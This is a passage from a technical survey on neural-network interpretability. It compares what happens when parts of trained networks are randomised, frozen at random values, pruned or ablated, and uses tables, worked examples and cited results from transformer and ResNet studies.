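With two layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers, these models scored 100% on retrieval, ten-digit addition, balanced parentheses and modular addition (addition in which the total wraps around to zero when it reaches a fixed number, here 199). With vectors of 16 numbers, they scored only 1.3% on modular addition, whereas a fully trained model of the same size scored 97.2%. A random network therefore has to be large to make up for the lack of training inside it.

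Training only the output layer was not enough, giving 0.4% accuracy on new modular addition problems and 17.7% on retrieval. Training only the embeddings gave 100% on retrieval, ten-digit addition and parentheses, but only 1.2% on modular addition. The trained parts have to learn both which signals to send into the random network and how to decode its output.

Zhong and Andreas found that the successful embeddings often confine the activations to a small part of the available space. On modular addition, ten of the 1,024 directions accounted for 63.6% of the variance after the first layer of the random network, compared with 21.5% in a fully trained model. They argue that the random network already performs a suitable calculation on activations confined in this way, and that training finds embeddings that use it.

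The approach works poorly when the task requires storing a lot of information. On a memorisation task, the random model learned 4.5% of the associations, while the fully trained model learned 80.5%. In language modelling on simple children's stories, a random model with about 10 million trainable weights had a loss of 2.64, about the same as a fully trained model with 0.7 million. The best fully trained models reached 1.35. The random model's stories were mostly grammatical but made little sense.

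Adding more random layers can also reduce accuracy. On ten-digit addition, Dong and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 100% with two random layers to 23.5% with eight. Successive random layers made the vectors of different tokens more alike, and so harder for the output layer to distinguish. Their fixed-mixing model still scored 100% with 16 layers, which they attribute to scaling the random values to avoid this collapse. That model also had trained MLPs, so the scaling may not be the only reason. A poor result with a frozen random part may reflect an unsuitable random distribution, so it is weak evidence that the task requires learned values there.

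### Why trained parts can learn to read a random one

A wide random matrix scrambles its input but loses very little of it. Let $R$ have $m$ rows and $n$ columns, with independent normally distributed entries of mean 0 and variance $1/m$. For any two inputs $x$ and $y$, the average squared distance between the outputs equals the squared distance between the inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Rx - Ry\rVert^2 = \lVert x-y\rVert^2 .$$

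A single draw typically differs from this average by a relative error of $\sqrt{2/m}$, which is 35% for $m = 16$ but only 4% for $m = 1{,}024$. Inputs that were far apart therefore stay far apart if the layer is wide. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the width needed to preserve all distances among $N$ inputs to a given accuracy grows only with the logarithm of $N$.

The next layer can also recover whatever it would have calculated from the original input. Suppose it needs the weighted sum $w^\top x$ but receives $Rx$. If $R$ has at least as many rows as columns, it can use the weights

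$$v = R\,(R^\top R)^{-1} w, \qquad\text{because}\qquad v^\top R x = w^\top (R^\top R)^{-1} R^\top R\, x = w^\top x .$$

The inverse exists for almost every random draw. In the re-randomised digit classifiers, the next layer kept the weights that fitted the old matrix. If that layer is trained with the random matrix in place, gradient descent can move its weights towards $v$.

A ReLU complicates this by setting about half of the outputs to zero. But in a transformer, the first MLP matrix typically has four times as many outputs as inputs. With 512 inputs and 2,048 outputs, about 1,024 outputs remain nonzero, and each gives one linear equation in the 512 unknown inputs. These equations are usually more than enough to determine the inputs.

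The ReLU can even make a random layer useful in its own right. Suppose a network must answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and the other is 0. No weighted sum of the two inputs with a threshold can do this. Now put two ReLU units with the random weights (0.9, −0.7) and (−0.8, 1.0) in between:

| Input | Output of the random units | Sum | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | no |
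| (1, 0) | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | yes |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1.0) | 1.0 | yes |
| (1, 1) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | no |

The last layer only has to add the two outputs and output "yes" if the sum is above 0.6. This random draw was lucky, since two units with only positive weights would not have helped, but a layer with hundreds of units will almost certainly contain suitable ones. The network would fail without the random layer, even though nothing in that layer was learned from data.

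The argument extends, in theory, to whole transformers. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) proves that a suitable prompt can make a transformer with entirely random weights reproduce a standard statistical estimator, which predicts a value by averaging known examples and counting closer ones more heavily.

Even when a random part preserves information, training may not be able to use it. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) compared a frozen six-layer random transformer with a frozen slice of the same width from the pretrained model Gemma 4 31B. The random transformer did worse on copying, on addition and on predicting the next step of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that changes by a simple rule. On the last task, its training loss stayed at 0.693 for 50,000 steps, which is the loss from guessing between two equally likely answers. Its vectors had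 5,376 numbers, so width alone was not enough for training to succeed.

### The same component before and after adaptation

Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, tested the MLP block of small one-layer transformers in two ways. They set the block's output to zero in a trained network, and they trained new networks with the MLP frozen at random weights. The networks learned to add 7 to a three-digit number, to add two numbers modulo 113, or to count how often each symbol occurs in a sequence. The table gives accuracy for the standard kind of MLP.

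| Task | MLP zeroed after training | MLP frozen at random during training |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 7 | 11.9% | 100% |
| Counting symbols | about 10% | 96.6% |
| Modular addition | 1.3% | 3.9% |

On the first two tasks, the normally trained network depends almost completely on its MLP, but a network trained with a fixed random MLP can still do very well. An experimenter who looked only at the second column might wrongly conclude that a normally trained network does not use its MLP for adding 7.

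A frozen MLP still transforms every token's vector, and the example with two random units shows how much that can contribute. The second column therefore doesn't measure what attention can achieve alone, although Smithline and Mascioli interpret it that way. Measuring that would require training the network without an MLP.

The failure on modular addition does not prove that the task needs a trained MLP, because the models of Zhong and Andreas solved a similar task with everything between the embeddings and the output layer random. Those models had two layers instead of one and vectors eight times as long. Even in the smaller networks, some random MLPs seem to be good enough. When Smithline and Mascioli used a type of MLP that multiplies two projections of its input together, accuracy varied widely over five runs, with a mean of 58.5% and a standard deviation of 46.4 points.

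In larger language models, how much a replacement harms performance depends on how much training follows it. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) studied a model with 124 million weights and 144 attention heads. They chose the quarter of the heads whose attention varied least between inputs and replaced each head's attention pattern with a fixed one, usually its average pattern. The value matrices continued to train. Making the replacement between 25% and 60% of the way through training raised the final perplexity by about 0.7%, while making the same replacement after training raised it by 8.2%.

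One of the five fixed patterns they compared was a control with random preferences for certain positions and distances. When they substituted the patterns halfway through training, all five raised perplexity by between 0.66% and 0.78%. With half the training still to come, it made little difference whether the pattern reflected anything the heads had learned, although the average pattern was consistently better than the random control. The choice of heads mattered more, since choosing them at random nearly doubled the increase in perplexity.

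Li and colleagues found that the heads whose replacement did the least immediate damage were not always the best ones to replace before further training. A measure of each head's influence on the residual stream better predicted the immediate damage, but selecting heads by how little their attention varied gave lower perplexity after the model had adapted.

Heads with fixed patterns also continued to contribute. Perplexity rose by 2.5% when Li and colleagues fixed half of the heads, and by 3.0% when they instead removed those heads and gave the model the same amount of training.

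### When the fully trained network is a poor standard

A frozen random part sometimes matches a trained one because the trained part learned nothing useful. In *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification*, Coser, Zollo and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to classify long sequences, including images read pixel by pixel. Freezing all the attention weights at random values did not lower accuracy on four of the five tasks, and on images accuracy rose from 50.3% to 53.5%. Accuracy fell only on the fifth task, which requires tracing a long curve, from 67.2% to the 50% expected from guessing.

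Coser and colleagues also trained the same models to fill in hidden parts of the input sequences before showing them any labels. This used no new data, yet accuracy rose to about 72% on images and from 65% to 89% on text. The earlier results therefore do not establish that learned attention is unnecessary for the four tasks.

In single-layer networks, the gain on images came mostly from the query and key matrices. Starting with these matrices from the first stage and random values everywhere else, then training the whole network on the labels, gave 60.7% accuracy, compared with 48.6% from a fully random start. Starting with everything from the first stage except these matrices gave only 50.2%.

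A simplified model offers a partial explanation for why the labels alone did not teach the network to use attention. These classifiers average the output over all positions before choosing a class, and at the start of training each token attends about equally to all the others. In the simplified model, the average depends only on how much attention each token receives in total. Shifting attention towards neighbouring tokens without changing those totals has no immediate effect on the loss, so the gradient does not move the weights in that direction. Training the network to fill in a hidden part of the sequence does reward attention to neighbours, because neighbouring parts tend to be similar. The frozen model matched the standard one on images because neither had learned to use attention well.

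## Does randomising a part agree with pruning it?

Randomising a part and pruning it often give different results, because pruning removes the part's contribution while randomising replaces it with an arbitrary one. After randomisation, later layers lose the signal and also receive noise. A network can therefore work after a part is pruned but fail after it is randomised. The reverse also happens, when the network needs something in that position but random values are enough.

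### Single weights, heads and layers

The finest-grained pruning sets single weights to zero. The standard method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero. Other methods estimate how much removing each weight would raise the loss. Near a minimum of the loss, changing one weight by a small amount $\delta$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 h\delta^2$, where the curvature $h$ measures how sharply the loss responds to that weight. Pruning a weight $w$ changes it by $-w$, so it raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 hw^2$. Replacing the weight with a random value of mean zero and variance $s^2$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 h(w^2+s^2)$ on average. As with a whole layer, the $w^2$ term comes from lost signal and the $s^2$ term from added noise.

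The table compares two weights for $s^2 = 0.001$.

| Weight | Value | Curvature | Cost of pruning | Average cost of randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 100 | 0.00005 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.000055 |

The two weights are equally safe to prune, but for different reasons. A is safe only because it is already almost zero. The loss is very sensitive to it, so randomising it raises the loss about 1,000 times as much as pruning it does. B is safe because changing it hardly affects the rest of the network, and randomising it raises the loss only 10% more than pruning it does. The formula ignores interactions between weights, which matter when an experimenter changes many at once.

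Pruning an attention head removes one term from the sum that its layer adds to the residual stream. *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024) cites several earlier studies in which some heads in translation models were unnecessary after training. *ElastiFormer* (2024) removed randomly chosen heads and MLP layers from Gemma-2-2b-it, a small language model, and found that removing a few of either had almost no effect on performance. Performance fell faster as more MLP layers were removed than as more heads were, but an MLP layer is also a much larger part of the model than a head.

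Pruning a whole layer that has a residual connection leaves the residual stream unchanged. Without such a connection, pruning joins the layer's neighbours directly, which can produce the reverse disagreement, where pruning a layer does more harm than randomising it. Veit and colleagues could not remove any layer from their VGG network without serious damage, yet the VGG networks of Zhang and colleagues still worked after their upper layers were reset to their initial weights. The next layer could apparently still use signals from a reset layer, but not signals that had skipped a layer.

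Pruning single weights can also eliminate whole layers. In *Layer Collapse Can Be Induced by Unstructured Pruning*, Liao and colleagues (2026) concentrate weight pruning in certain layers until they can remove those layers completely. Networks with excess capacity lose little or no performance from this.

### The same blocks reset, frozen and removed

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison, in residual networks. They took every residual block except the first in each stage and treated these blocks in three ways. The table shows the percentage of test images each network misclassified.

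| Dataset and network | Intact | One block re-initialised | All blocks frozen at random | All blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50 layers | 8.40 | 9.77 | 11.74 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR-10, 101 layers | 8.53 | 8.87 | 9.21 | 9.23 |
| CIFAR-10, 152 layers | 8.54 | 8.74 | 9.17 | 9.23 |
| ImageNet, 50 layers | 34.74 | 38.54 | 44.36 | 41.50 |
| ImageNet, 101 layers | 32.78 | 33.84 | 36.03 | 41.50 |
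| ImageNet, 152 layers | 31.74 | 32.42 | 35.75 | 41.50 |

The re-initialisation figures are averages from resetting one block at a time in trained networks. For the last two columns, Zhang and colleagues trained new networks with all of those blocks frozen or missing from the start, so the other layers could adapt. The error after removal is the same at every depth because removal always leaves the same small network, with one block per stage.

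The small increase in error from resetting one block is a poor predictor of the increase from training without any of these blocks. In the 152-layer network on ImageNet, resetting a block raises the error by 0.7 percentage points on average, while training without the 46 blocks raises it by 9.8 points.

Freezing and removing are easier to compare with each other because the two networks have the same trainable weights and differ only in the random blocks. On ImageNet, the 152-layer network has an error of 41.50% with the blocks removed and 35.75% with them frozen at random values. Zhang and colleagues conclude that random projections followed by non-linear functions seem necessary to maintain accuracy on this task.

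Their 50-layer networks do not fit that conclusion. Error is higher with random blocks than with those blocks removed, by 2.9 points on ImageNet and 2.5 on CIFAR-10, even though the other layers were trained with the random blocks in place. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference. They report one figure for each frozen network, without the variation between training runs, but the same reversal on two datasets makes chance a less likely explanation. Whether a random block is better than no block therefore depends on the network as well as the task.

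### Deleting and reordering layers in language models

Trained language models can still work after many of their middle layers are deleted or rearranged. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones, without further training, in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion weights. The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token.

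That range can't include the first layer, since deleting or moving it was catastrophic in every model. The predictions then spread almost evenly across tokens instead of concentrating on one wrong token. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, which puts each token's vector into the form that the other layers use. In some models, swapping the last two layers had a similar effect.

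In the middle of the models, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. After a swap, both layers still contribute, though each receives an input it was not trained on. The deleted layers were therefore doing something useful even where deleting them seemed to do little harm.

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, made larger changes to Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. They altered a run of middle layers, made the run longer and longer, and measured performance on several benchmarks. From least to most harmful, the changes were:

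1. running the layers side by side on the same input, averaging their outputs, and feeding the average back in, three times over
2. running the layers in random order
3. running them in reverse order
4. running them side by side once
5. skipping them
6. giving every layer in the run the weights of the model's central layer.

The last two compare removing a contribution with replacing it most directly, and they show that a wrong contribution can be worse than none even when it isn't random. Skipping the layers made performance decline gradually, whereas replacing them with copies of the central layer soon reduced it to chance. The copies had trained weights of a normal size, and later layers can usually use the kind of output they produced. But repeating the same layer pushed the activations further and further from the range that the later layers were trained on, which skipping did not do.

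Copied layers may do more harm than random ones. If five layers each add the same vector to the residual stream, the squared length of the sum is 25 times that of one vector, but only about five times if the vectors are independent, random and of the same length. The comparison is rough because each copy receives a different input and so does not add exactly the same vector. Sun and colleagues did not test random weights.

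Replacing one layer's weights with another's can leave a model's predictions almost unchanged. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, tried this with every pair of layers in GPT-2 Medium and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the intact and altered predictions. It was 0.036 for the fifth and sixth layers, but 2.60 for the first and second. Garcia then used two tests to choose layers to remove. One measures the change in predictions when one layer's weights replace another's, and the other measures the change when the two layers trade places.

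In Qwen3-8B, the layers chosen by swapping layers were several times safer to remove than those chosen by replacement. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests did equally well. The damage from replacing a layer was therefore a good guide to pruning in only one of the two models, and these tests used trained replacements rather than random ones. Choosing layers by the similarity of their activations also worked badly in Qwen3-8B. Removing three layers chosen that way raised perplexity by 24.3%, compared with 10.2% for three chosen by swapping.

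The task can change the result just as much. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, set all the attention and MLP weights in one layer at a time to zero. On mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 60–80% when they zeroed the most important layers (layer 23 in Qwen 2.5 7B, and layers 15 and 18 in Llama 3.1 8B). On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the largest drop was 10–30%. Without layer 23, Qwen still wrote mostly fluent text. The same layers were critical for mathematics in versions of both models given further training, including reinforcement learning.

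Answer length may explain part of the contrast. If a solution has 100 steps and the damaged model gets each one right 99% of the time, only 37% of solutions are free of errors. Small errors have less chance to accumulate in a short factual answer. But length can't explain why one layer matters so much more than its neighbours. Sun and colleagues also found that mathematics suffered most from changes to the order of layers. In one example, a model with parallel layers set up a shopping problem correctly but calculated 42 × 3 as 142.

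### Attention layers and MLP layers

Removing attention layers usually harms performance much less than removing MLP layers. In *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed half of the attention layers from Llama 3 70B. Performance fell by 1.8% and the model ran 43.4% faster, whereas removing MLP layers made performance collapse.

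An earlier version of the study, *What Matters in Transformers?* (2024), defines a layer's importance as $1 - \cos(X, Y)$, where $X$ is the residual stream before the layer and $Y$ is the stream after it. The method prunes the layers with the lowest importance first. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Model | Intact | 8 attention layers removed | 8 MLP layers removed | 8 whole blocks removed |
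|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 70.3 | 69.8 | 53.4 | 58.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 68.2 | 68.1 | 61.9 | 60.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 73.9 | 73.7 | 72.5 | 67.7 |

Mistral did worse without eight MLP layers than without eight whole blocks, even though each block includes an MLP layer. The method scores MLP layers and blocks separately, so the two sets may come from different depths. An attention layer may also hurt performance when its own MLP layer no longer processes its output.

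Removing attention layers hurt smaller models more. Llama 3 8B's average score fell from 67.6 to 55.4 when 16 of its 32 attention layers were removed, whereas the 70B model lost less than two points when half of its attention layers were removed.

Here randomisation and pruning broadly agree. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that randomising the first MLP matrix did more damage than randomising either kind of attention matrix. *Enhancing Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models* (2024) cites an earlier study which found that whole MLP blocks were less robust than whole attention blocks to both re-initialisation and re-randomisation.

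In a 2026 study, He and colleagues found that attention layers change the residual stream very little even in models with random weights, partly because the layers' outputs are small. This may explain why randomising an attention layer can give similar results to pruning it. If a random attention layer adds almost nothing, replacing a trained layer with one is nearly the same as removing the trained layer.

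Averaging probably contributes to this. A head with random weights tends to spread its attention over many tokens. If it attends equally to 100 tokens whose value vectors are independent, their average has a hundredth of the squared length of one of them. Real tokens have more similar value vectors, so the reduction is smaller. An MLP layer processes each token separately, so it doesn't average out noise across tokens.

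Even among pruning methods, there may be no single correct ranking of layers. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) argues that whether a layer is redundant depends on the calibration objective and the dataset, which together determine what counts as damage. The conference version, *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models*, tested seven search algorithms on three model families and found that different objectives led to qualitatively different choices of layers. A disagreement between a randomisation test and a pruning test may therefore come from a difference in objective or dataset, so a fair comparison has to keep both the same.

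### Randomisation as a control for pruning methods

Pruning researchers also use randomisation to find out what a pruning method has identified. The method outputs a mask that marks which weights to keep (1) and which to remove (0). For example, applying the mask (1, 0, 1, 0) to the weights (0.5, −0.3, 0.8, 0.1) gives (0.5, 0, 0.8, 0).

One control shuffles the mask within each layer. This might change the mask from (1, 0, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 1, 0), which keeps the same number of weights but a different set, (0, −0.3, 0.8, 0). Another control keeps the mask and redraws the surviving weights, for example as (−0.2, 0, 0.4, 0). After either change, the network is trained in full. If it becomes as accurate as it does with the original mask and weights, then the method's choice of weights (in the first control) or their starting values (in the second) did not contribute to the method's success.

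Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, applied both controls to four methods that prune before training:

- *Magnitude pruning* removes the smallest initial weights.
- *SNIP* removes weights for which the product of weight and gradient is smallest, as an estimate of how little each affects the loss.
- *GraSP* tries to keep the weights that help gradients flow through the network.
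- *SynFlow* keeps weights that lie on strong paths from input to output.

Neither control lowered the accuracy of any of these methods, and shuffling sometimes raised it. The methods helped only by setting the fraction of each layer to remove. Magnitude pruning, for example, removes the smallest weights in the whole network, so it takes more from layers whose initial weights have a smaller variance. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer the same variance, magnitude pruning did no better than random pruning.

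They also reversed each method's scores so that it removed the weights it rated most important. This lowered accuracy for three of the methods but not for GraSP, which casts doubt on the idea behind GraSP. *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods* (2020) used the insensitivity to shuffling to design a new method. The method set the fraction of weights to prune in each layer without looking at any data, then pruned at random within the layers. It matched or beat the existing methods for pruning before training.

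The choice of which weights to keep does matter in a trained network. When the mask comes from magnitude pruning after training, shuffling and redrawing both lower accuracy. These masks are also much better than those chosen before training. In a 16-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10, pruning after training could remove 93.1% of the weights without loss of accuracy, compared with 59% for the best methods before training and 20% for random pruning. When Frankle and colleagues applied magnitude pruning, SNIP and SynFlow later in training, accuracy rose and the networks became more sensitive to shuffling and redrawing. The methods' failure to select useful weights before training was therefore largely due to when they were applied.

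Singh and Liu offer a partial explanation for the insensitivity. They measured how far each control shifted the distribution of the surviving weights. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into another. For SNIP in a small digit classifier, the distance was 0.0084 after redrawing and 0.0083 after shuffling, compared with 0.0437 after pruning at random across the whole network.

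But similar distributions can't be enough in general, because re-initialisation and re-randomisation had very different effects on the digit classifiers of Mason-Williams and colleagues. The pruned networks had the advantage of being trained after the change.

More recent work suggests that selection before training can also be specific. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) applied similar controls to a 20-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. The networks found by its search method consistently beat their randomised versions, especially when few weights remained.

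### Pruning virtual weights

A part that seems prunable need not be one of the network's actual weights. In the Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson of the AI company Anthropic pruned "virtual weights", which describe the direct effect of one interpretable unit on another. Suppose input token $i$ adds the vector $e_i$ to the residual stream, and the model scores output token $j$ by multiplying the stream by a vector $u_j$. The direct effect of $i$ on the score of $j$ is then the virtual weight

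$$v_{ij} = u_j^\top e_i .$$

Similar products connect tokens, positions and outputs through the attention heads and the MLP block. For the MLP block, Turner and colleagues used a trained substitute whose units are easier to interpret. Their one-layer transformer had 2.9 million ordinary weights but about 331 million virtual ones.

They scored each virtual weight in two ways. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much the output probabilities would change without it, and its helpfulness is how much the loss would rise. Both are in nats, the unit of a loss calculated with natural logarithms. Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, or perplexity by about 1%. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07 nats, or perplexity by about 7%.

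Removing 70% of the virtual weights still leaves about 99 million, some 34 times the number of original weights, so this does not mean that 70% of the transformer is redundant. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1% of the virtual weights, roughly the original number, performance suffered badly. No change to the original weights would remove just one virtual weight, because each original weight contributes to many virtual ones. Randomising an original matrix would alter a huge number of virtual weights at once.

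The size of a virtual weight predicted its effect poorly. The largest one leading directly from the token "IN" to an output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight is about a thousand times less effective than that token's most effective weights because other paths outweigh it, and its small effect is harmful.

This connection resembles weight B in the earlier table, which is large but hardly affects the result. Giving the connection a random value of similar size would probably do little damage. Randomising a virtual weight that has little effect only because it is close to zero could do much more damage than removing it. Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights but did not randomise them, so both predictions are untested.

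## How does randomising weights differ from intervening on activations?

Pruning and randomisation both change the network, so they affect every input it processes afterwards. Researchers who study language models more often leave the weights alone and overwrite a component's activations while the model is running. The component still calculates its usual output, but later layers receive a different value in its place. The experimenter chooses that value directly, whereas the output of a randomised component depends on the input and on which random weights were drawn.

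### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Suppose a unit outputs 2, 4, 4 and 10 on the four inputs in a small dataset. Zero ablation replaces each of these outputs with 0. Mean ablation replaces each with the average, 5, although the unit never outputs 5 on these inputs. Resample ablation replaces each with the unit's output on an input drawn at random from the same dataset, so the 2 might become a 10.

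Li and Janson classify all three as total ablations, because the replacement does not depend on the current input. Adding noise to the output is a partial ablation, since the noisy value still depends on the input. By this definition, randomising a layer's weights is also a partial ablation. A random matrix $R$ turns the input $x$ into $Rx$, which varies with $x$ and, in a wide layer, preserves most of the information in $x$.

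The three replacements also disturb the network by different amounts. If a unit's output has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ over the dataset, the average squared changes are as follows.

| Replacement | Average squared change | In the example ($\mu = 5$, $\sigma^2 = 9$) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | $\sigma^2$ | 9 |
| Resample | $2\sigma^2$ | 18 |
| Zero | $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$ | 34 |

Resampling a unit's output causes twice the average squared change that mean ablation does, because the replacement varies as much as the original. The replacement's variance adds the second $\sigma^2$, which corresponds to the noise that random weights inject. If the unit's average output is zero, zero ablation and mean ablation are identical.

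### The least harmful constant

As with random weights, the size of the squared change does not determine the damage. Li and Janson therefore search directly for the least harmful constant, a method they call optimal ablation:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M_A(x,a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_A(x,a)$ is its prediction when component $A$ always outputs $a$, and $L$ measures the difference between them. No formula gives $a^*$, so it is estimated by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

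They justify this choice by arguing that an importance score should measure how well the model could have done without the component's information about the input. Every total ablation deletes all of that information, so if one does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from the value it inserts. The best constant also does no more damage than any other total ablation. Resample ablation, for example, inserts many different values, and its average damage is the average of the damage each value would do as a constant, which can't be lower than the damage from the best constant.

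For the median component in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. Resampling was thus very roughly twice as harmful as using the mean, in line with the squared changes above. The mean is the constant that minimises squared change, but it still did about three times the damage of the constant that minimises loss, which optimal ablation uses. This remaining difference comes from how later layers respond.

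The best constant depends on the dataset. If every test image shows the digit 1, a constant can lead the later layers to output "1", and ablating a whole layer may not hurt performance. Mean ablation has the same weakness. A low score is therefore informative only if the examples require different answers.

### How much the choice matters in practice

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared ways of replacing activations in two models that predict the next token (OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B), one that fills in hidden words (RoBERTa Large) and a vision transformer. They overwrote randomly chosen activations in the attention heads, just before the output matrix. The replacements were zero, the mean, resampled values and the "peak", which is the value an activation takes most often (4 in the example above). The table gives accuracy in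 per cent after they replaced half of the activations.

| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Peak | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Resample | 26.0–29.9 | 17.9–27.0 | 16.1–24.8 | 39.3 |

The results for the three constants are within four points of each other in every model, which makes sense because most of the activations are centred on zero. Resampling did much more damage, especially in the language models. The ranges cover replacement values taken from runs on random characters, random tokens and text written by OPT. Random characters are unlike normal input, which could exaggerate the damage. But values from the OPT text did the most damage in Mistral and RoBERTa, so unusual input does not fully explain the effect.

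The ranking changed when Pochinkov and colleagues replaced 90% of the activation values. In RoBERTa, values from random tokens then gave a lower loss than zeros (11.3 against 13.0) but lower accuracy (7.6% against 11.2%).

Zero and mean ablation also gave similar results for a few carefully selected heads. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that particular abilities depend on. They zeroed random subsets of heads, measured accuracy each time, and fitted a regression that attributes the drops in accuracy to as few heads as possible. For mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, this took 100 evaluations, compared with the 1,024 needed to zero each head separately.

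Zeroing the top five heads lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6 percentage points. Replacing their outputs with the mean lowered it by 36.3 points. The standard deviations were 6.8 and 5.9 points, so the two results are hard to tell apart. Zeroing five random heads lowered GSM8K accuracy by 6.0 points. When the top five heads were ablated, average accuracy on general language benchmarks fell by only 1.0 point with either method.

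Most of the loss therefore can't come from removing the heads' average output, because mean ablation leaves that in place. The comparison slightly favours zero ablation, since Bair and colleagues chose the heads by how much damage zeroing them does. They did not try optimal ablation, which might do less damage than either. In preliminary tests, the model did badly when the researchers kept the heads for a task and zeroed most of the others, so the heads aren't enough for mathematics by themselves.

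### Activation patching, step by step

In activation patching, the replacement value comes from a run that the experimenter has chosen. In an example from Li and Janson, GPT-2 small has to continue the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". It correctly answers "John". If the second "Mary" becomes "John", the right answer becomes "Mary", and the rest of the sentence stays the same. A convenient score is the natural logarithm of the probability of "John" divided by the probability of "Mary". With made-up probabilities, a test of one attention head goes like this:

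1. Run the model on the original prompt. "John" gets 80% and "Mary" 4%, so the score is $\ln 20 = 3.0$.
2. Run it on the altered prompt and save the head's output at the last token. The probabilities are now the other way round, and the score is −3.0.
3. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite the head's output at the last token with the saved one. Later layers calculate as usual from there.
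4. Compare the scores. "John" now gets 55% and "Mary" 20%, so the score is 1.0. The copied output has moved the score by 2.0 out of a possible 6.0, or a third of the way.

This is the corrupting direction. In the restoring direction, the experimenter saves the head's output from the original prompt, inserts it into the run on the altered prompt, and measures how far the score rises from −3.0 towards 3.0.

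Patching in the two directions can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose two heads track who gave the apple, and their signals, $a$ and $b$, are each 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. The effect of patching one head depends on how later layers combine $a$ and $b$.

| Score | Corrupting one head | Restoring one head |
|---|---|---|
| $6\max(a,b) - 3$ (either signal is enough) | 0% | 100% |
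| $6\min(a,b) - 3$ (both are necessary) | 100% | 0% |
| $3a + 3b - 3$ (the signals add up) | 50% | 50% |

Corrupting a head's signal tests whether the model needs it when everything else is intact. Restoring the signal tests whether it is enough to bring the answer back when everything else comes from the altered prompt. An experimenter who runs only one of these tests could miss both heads in the first row or both heads in the second.

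Resample ablation is a corrupting patch that takes the replacement activation from a randomly chosen input. Using a closely matched input instead makes the test more specific. For example, a head that detects that a name should come next gives the same output on two versions of a sentence that both call for a name, so copying its output from one to the other changes nothing. Copying its output from a random sentence would remove that information too.

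Li and Janson also averaged the damage from corrupting patches over many prompts, replacing the names in each prompt with random other names. They regard this average as perhaps the best earlier measure of a component's importance when good prompt pairs exist. Optimal ablation ranked GPT-2 small's components in nearly the same order as this average did, with a rank correlation of 0.907. The correlation was about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

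But good pairs of prompts are often hard to find. The two prompts should match token for token except where the relevant information differs, and someone has to decide for each task what that information is. For a broad ability such as writing a coherent essay, it's unclear what the altered prompt should be. Weight randomisation, like zero ablation, doesn't need pairs, so it works with any dataset.

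### Four differences

The table compares the methods on the scope of the change, the information that survives, the signal later layers receive, and the question the result answers.

| Method | Inputs affected | Information about the input in the new output | Signal to later layers | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight randomisation | All | Often most of it, but scrambled | Unfamiliar, possibly the wrong size | Does the network need the learned weights? |
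| Zero ablation | All | None | Constant, possibly unusual | Does it need any output from this component? |
| Mean ablation | All in a dataset | None | Constant, often closer to normal | Does it need the output to vary? |
| Resample ablation | All in a dataset | None, but much about another input | Familiar, but may contradict other components | Does it need the output to match the input? |
| Optimal ablation | All in a dataset | None | The least harmful constant | How well could it do without the information? |
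| Activation patching | One pair at a time | Whatever the two prompts share | Familiar, and mostly consistent with the rest | Does this component carry the difference between the prompts? |

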